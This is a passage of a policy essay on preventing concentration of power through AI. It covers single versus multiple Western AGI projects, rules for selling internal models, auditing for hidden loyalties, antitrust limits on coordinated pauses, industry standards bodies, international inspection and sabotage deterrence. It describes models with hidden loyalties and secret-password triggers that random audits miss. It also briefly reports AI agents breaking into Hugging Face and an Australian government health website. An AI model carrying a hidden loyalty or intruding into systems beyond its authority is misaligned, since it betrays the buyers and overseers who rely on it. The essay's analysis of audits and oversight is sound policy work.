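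The estimates may also be too high. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own fields, and people worried about AI are more likely to join such a survey. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Saeri and colleagues found particularly strong disagreement about power centralization and a few other risks with no past cases to count.

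The list of top concerns is probably better evidence than the percentages, because every expert chose from all 24 risks and nobody had to put a number on an unprecedented event. It shows that many experts take the danger seriously, though more than three quarters of those surveyed ranked three other risks above it. One participant called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical measures alone can do little to change that.

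## Ways to keep control divided

Several equally capable AI developers can check one another, but each has reason to hurry, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind. A single developer could take its time, but nobody outside it could overrule it. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level of capability so that none could overpower the others, but the tighter race would leave each less time to make its systems safe. She also thinks it would be hard to keep the companies level with any precision.

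### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that the United States and its allies would probably do more harm than good by merging their work on artificial general intelligence.

The clearest benefit of concentrating AI development is that Western companies would stop racing one another. Having fewer developers would also mean fewer chances of a catastrophic mistake. If each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. But a government could also slow the race by regulating several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies have reason to look for faults in their competitors' systems, and some customers will prefer a safer product if they can recognise one.

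Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices made them choose it, and that those companies then usually take more interest in those practices. In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that stays in front to set an example also makes everyone else move faster. Amodei concedes this, and the two disagree mostly about whether Anthropic's practices are good enough to justify the extra speed.

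A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might give the merged project a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop halfway.

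A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could get the best government help, but it would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects a merger to improve security more against thieves with modest resources than against China, which has the means to try harder.

Forethought objects to the merged project mainly because of the power it would have. The project would have no competitors with the expertise to recognise its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would probably also grow closer to the government, since a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. A charter could forbid the project to lobby and require it to sell access. But without the competition that makes other companies sell their models to stay in business, the project would sell only because of that requirement, which it might be powerful enough to change.

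Whether this objection outweighs the benefits depends heavily on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger cuts that risk by a fifth but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 10 percent, the merger lowers it by 2 points, which is less than the 5 points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 50 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points, which is more than it adds. These figures are invented, but Forethought's researchers put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who puts it much higher could accept the rest of their reasoning and still want a merger.

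Forethought doesn't think a merger of AI developers is inevitable, so it disagrees with people who favour planning a good one now for that reason. It expects the market to have room for more than one developer, and thinks a government can get what it needs through contracts. It cares more about how well governments design the arrangement than about whether they choose one project or several, and it suggests some hybrids. One project could do the basic training and safety testing, then share models slightly behind its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. Or several developers could remain, but need a central body's permission to train a much more capable model. In the first hybrid, a loyalty hidden in the shared model could pass into every company's version. In the second, anyone who wanted to favour one developer would only have to gain control of the central body.

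### Selling internal models and obeying the law

Cotra proposes two rules for a world that still has several AI companies. The first would require a company to sell any model it uses internally, so that its executives could not keep the best AI to themselves. To enforce this, a regulator would need to know which models the company runs, and Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify that information.

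A company required to give others access to its models could technically comply while charging an absurd price or reserving nearly all its chips for itself. Forethought's version of the rule therefore requires cheap access to models close to the leader's best. An exemption for safety testing would also be hard to avoid, and even a 30-day test before release would give the leader a much larger advantage if research sped up.

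Forethought suggests a limit that adjusts to the pace of research. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows tenfold a year, the leader can stay a year ahead. If it grew ten times as fast, the lead would shrink to about five weeks. As intended, the leader would lose much of the benefit of automating its research first, but thieves would have more places to steal good weights from.

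Cotra's selling rule can also force a company to either sell a model it considers unsafe or stop using it. OpenAI would have faced this choice at the end of September 2026, when it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts. The requirement is severe but perhaps right, since a model too unreliable to sell may also be too unreliable to help design its successor.

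Cotra's other rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. An army could then buy AI with less worry that it would obey the seller. The rule does less to restrain a government, which can change the law or interpret it in secret. A Chinese model that obeyed Chinese law would have to support state intelligence work. An American one might carry out surveillance that Anthropic's terms forbid but the law allows. Cotra does not say whether a company could still train its models to refuse some lawful requests. Allowing this would leave the company with some of the power that worries her, but forbidding it would remove a restraint on officials.

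### Suppliers, auditors and independent researchers

An army that buys AI from several companies depends less on any one of them. If each supplier has a 2 percent chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 2 percent chance of being entirely compromised. With five independent suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to almost 10 percent, but each controls only a fifth of the army. A defence ministry should probably accept the higher chance of a smaller loss, because it can survive losing a fifth of its forces.

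Dividing an army among AI models from several suppliers protects the public from its own government much less reliably. If an unlawful order needs 15 of 20 units and five models run four units each, four of the five models have to obey. When each model refuses 10 percent of the time, the order succeeds 92 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if one model runs every unit. When each refuses half the time, the order succeeds 19 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under one model. Dividing the army therefore helps only if the models are fairly likely to refuse, and the government that buys them can choose suppliers whose models rarely do. A legislature could require several suppliers and set its own rules for when the models refuse.

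Audits for hidden loyalties would help however many suppliers there are, but testing a finished model may miss them. If a loyalty affects the model's response to only one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of finding it, and would need about 3 million prompts for a 95 percent chance. If the trigger is a secret password, random prompts may never find it. The auditor would do better to examine the training data, find out who could change it, and confirm that the model the customer runs is the one that passed the audit.

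Checking a company's safety commitments requires people inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, including to its training processes, so that they can check those commitments and report incidents. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

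Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but such supervisors can miss serious misconduct. Federal examiners worked on site at Wells Fargo while its staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and their agency later concluded that it had missed repeated warnings. Bank examiners also have a legal right of access, whereas an evaluator whom a company invites in can lose access by being too critical. Amodei is therefore right to want governments to make such access compulsory for all frontier companies.

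Fladgate reports Elon Musk's idea that competing laboratories should test one another's models before release. The laboratories have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. They also have a motive to learn a competitor's methods and to exaggerate the faults they find, so an independent referee would have to decide which complaints were justified.

Auditors who have never worked at the frontier may not know what to look for, and most people can work there only by joining a closed developer. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a research commons to change this. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models for researchers from many institutions. He compares the commons to the internet, where open protocols let people build new services without asking a telephone company for permission.

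A commons could train auditors and publish methods for detecting hidden loyalties, and no company could withdraw those methods once they were published. But Konwinski admits that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. He hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to ideas that richer laboratories overlook. That may happen, but the public would still not have a system as strong as a runaway leader's to defend itself with. The commons would also depend on its donors. If a closed developer supplied most of its chips or models, researchers at the commons might hesitate to accuse that developer of wrongdoing.

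### When an agreement to slow down is a cartel

Competitors could also keep control divided by agreeing to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how a laboratory that slows down alone to be careful falls behind its competitors. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

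Suppose two laboratories each get 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5. Now suppose they agree to slow down, and an inspector catches cheating with probability q, early enough for the other laboratory to resume racing, so that both get 5. Cheating then yields an average of 10(1 − q) + 5q, or 10 − 5q, which is less than the 8 from keeping the agreement if the inspector catches more than 40 percent of cheating. If racing alone yielded 100 instead of 10, the inspector would have to catch about 97 percent.

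Competition law may forbid two laboratories from agreeing to pause, even if both want to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. One of these is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and an agreement not to develop or release new models closely resembles it.

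The courts have good reason to be suspicious. If three developers each planned to spend $5 billion on a new model, mainly to take customers from the other two, postponing all three models for a year would save them a combined $15 billion that year and leave their customers with older models. A judge would have trouble telling a sincere safety pause from a cartel with the same terms.

Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

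- If each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. In 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to pause for six months, and none did.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they have a better defence, but one company's failure still reduces another's output.
- If they sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it without hearing their reasons.

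A promise to notify competitors, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating all make a pause more likely to hold. They are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding led to dangerous buildings, and the court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers still have to consider years of lawsuits, triple damages and state prosecutors who act independently of the federal government. New guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC would help. The cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law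 are not conspiring.

Amodei asked for something narrower, a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, speaking only for himself, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulations and an exemption from competition law. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and that some lawyers agreed, since American authorities have long allowed companies to share information about cyber threats.

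Both sides may be right, because sharing safety information is different from agreeing to limit progress. Two companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw today. Agreeing to delay their next models would be legally risky, but the delay, unlike the warnings, would relieve the pressure to race. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

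Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A slowdown can preserve the leader's position if everyone slows down equally. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, not a reason to reject a slowdown. Amodei's five principles for legislation, published in November, include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the design of its successors. Such a limit would reduce the risk of losing control and, by making a lead of a few months less dangerous, the risk of one company outgrowing all the others. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

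### The planned Standards Authority

Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's report of 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies do not appear to have launched it yet.

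Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so a broker it expels can no longer do that work. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight as well, but the planned Authority would have none. Its enforcement powers are undecided, and a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

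*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that White House officials had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg had reportedly also advised President Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

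According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. People often connect this opposition with a different charge, that common standards would protect the largest laboratories. Ferguson and Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, both made that charge about regulation and the waiver. Some people in the industry also fear that the Authority would become a barrier to developers of open models. Meta and Nvidia are themselves enormous companies, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to want the race to continue because it sells chips to nearly everyone in it.

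The charge is plausible because testing has a fixed cost. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends half. Demis Hassabis addressed this in July, when he first proposed a standards body. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, his plan exempted start-ups and academic systems and gave independent experts a majority on the board, with seats for open-source representatives.

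That would answer much of the objection, but nobody has confirmed that the Authority will work this way. Its membership rules are unsettled, and Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face its first evaluations. They would escape the burden for now, and the public would get no assurance about their models. The definition of a frontier model will determine who has to comply later, so the three founders should not write it.

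Governments can enforce standards that an industry body cannot. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans for a regulator that would make frontier developers allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and pay significant penalties for violations. It also released the results of a review into how an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published thresholds, a starting date or a draft law. Australia has no AI laboratory of its own to protect, so it is a more neutral judge than the United States. But a developer could leave the Australian market at little cost, so the plan will have much more force if countries with larger markets copy it.

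### Inspection, a joint laboratory and sabotage

Under national rules, each government can let its own developers race against those of other countries. Altman seems to prefer an international inspectorate that would monitor the world's large data centres as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, because training frontier models takes huge numbers of chips, which come from very few factories.

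However, better algorithms let the same chips train more powerful models, while uranium does not become more powerful over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of 3.5 to 10 times for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips to train today could be trained with between 1,000 and about 8,000 two years later, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller sites. The nuclear agency did not face this difficulty, yet it inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s and learned of the country's secret enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

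The main objection is that the strongest states may not accept inspection. Under the nuclear treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, and the agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. An AI inspectorate with the same rules would supervise everyone except the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In September 2026, both showed little enthusiasm for Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than inspection but could help them build some trust.

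In a joint laboratory, governments would develop the most advanced AI together, so none of them would need to fear that another was about to win. CERN shows that such a partnership can last. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, each member has one vote on its council, and its convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. But a country gains little by taking a particle physics result for itself, while it might go to war over the results of a joint AI laboratory. The host country's police could also seize the building and the weights within hours. The laboratory could reduce this danger by dividing the chips and the keys to the weights among several countries.

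Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores what the best version of an international AGI project would be, and *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought describes both as works in progress that it does not currently plan to continue. The objection to a single Western project also applies to an international one. Having several governments on the board would make it harder for one ruler to misuse the laboratory, but if those governments agreed among themselves, no outside competitor could restrain them. The race would also continue if China stayed out.

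In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain each other through threats rather than trust. They argue that a state which tries to dominate the world with AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the attempt, perhaps secretly degrading its training runs at first and, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none will make the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think the world is already close to it. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

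This plan's weakness is that nobody knows exactly what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a training run that leads to dominance may look like any other from outside. A state that waits for proof may act too late, particularly if research has sped up tenfold and a rival's three-month lead is already decisive, but one that acts on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Threats of sabotage also don't protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them. And a state that could reliably disable every rival's data centres would have the power that Altman described as the terrible outcome, restrained only by its rivals' ability to strike back.

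### Remedies that conflict

Cotra's selling rule conflicts with safeguards against misuse. If the rule had been in force in the spring of 2026, Anthropic could not have limited its Mythos Preview model to organisations that repair software, and criminals could have bought the same help in finding flaws. A compromise would be to sell a safeguarded version to everyone and the full version to vetted buyers, including competitors, auditors and public bodies that are independent of the government. But a developer in charge of vetting can exclude its rivals, and a government in that role can exclude its critics.

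Forethought's weight-sharing rule conflicts with secrecy in a similar way. The rule would limit the leader's advantage over other developers, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to guard the weights of the most advanced models so that terrorists cannot steal them. Selling weights only to a few developers with strong security would reduce the conflict, but newcomers could hardly join that small group. Bostrom's worry that openness makes the race closer also applies to such a group.

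Transparency makes a country's data centres more vulnerable to attack, because inspectors need to know where they are and roughly what they do, and a saboteur could use the same information. A government worried about sabotage may therefore refuse inspections, or hide its most important data centre and show inspectors the others.

Cooperation on safety can also weaken the checks that competitors place on one another. Companies that meet every week to agree on standards and the pace of development may become reluctant to expose each other's failures. The planned Authority would be safer if members had to publish their agreements and an outsider could bring complaints. A legal exemption for a slowdown should cover only specified dangers and expire unless legislators renew it.

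Embedded auditors conflict with fewer of the other measures, and many of those measures depend on them. Without people inside the companies, a regulator cannot tell which internal models a developer should be selling, whether it has slowed down, or whose orders its models follow. A government could require embedded auditors now without deciding whether one project is better than several. It would have to pay them from public funds or a levy on the whole industry, and let them report to legislators and courts as well as to ministers, because an auditor who answers only to the executive could become another means of state control.
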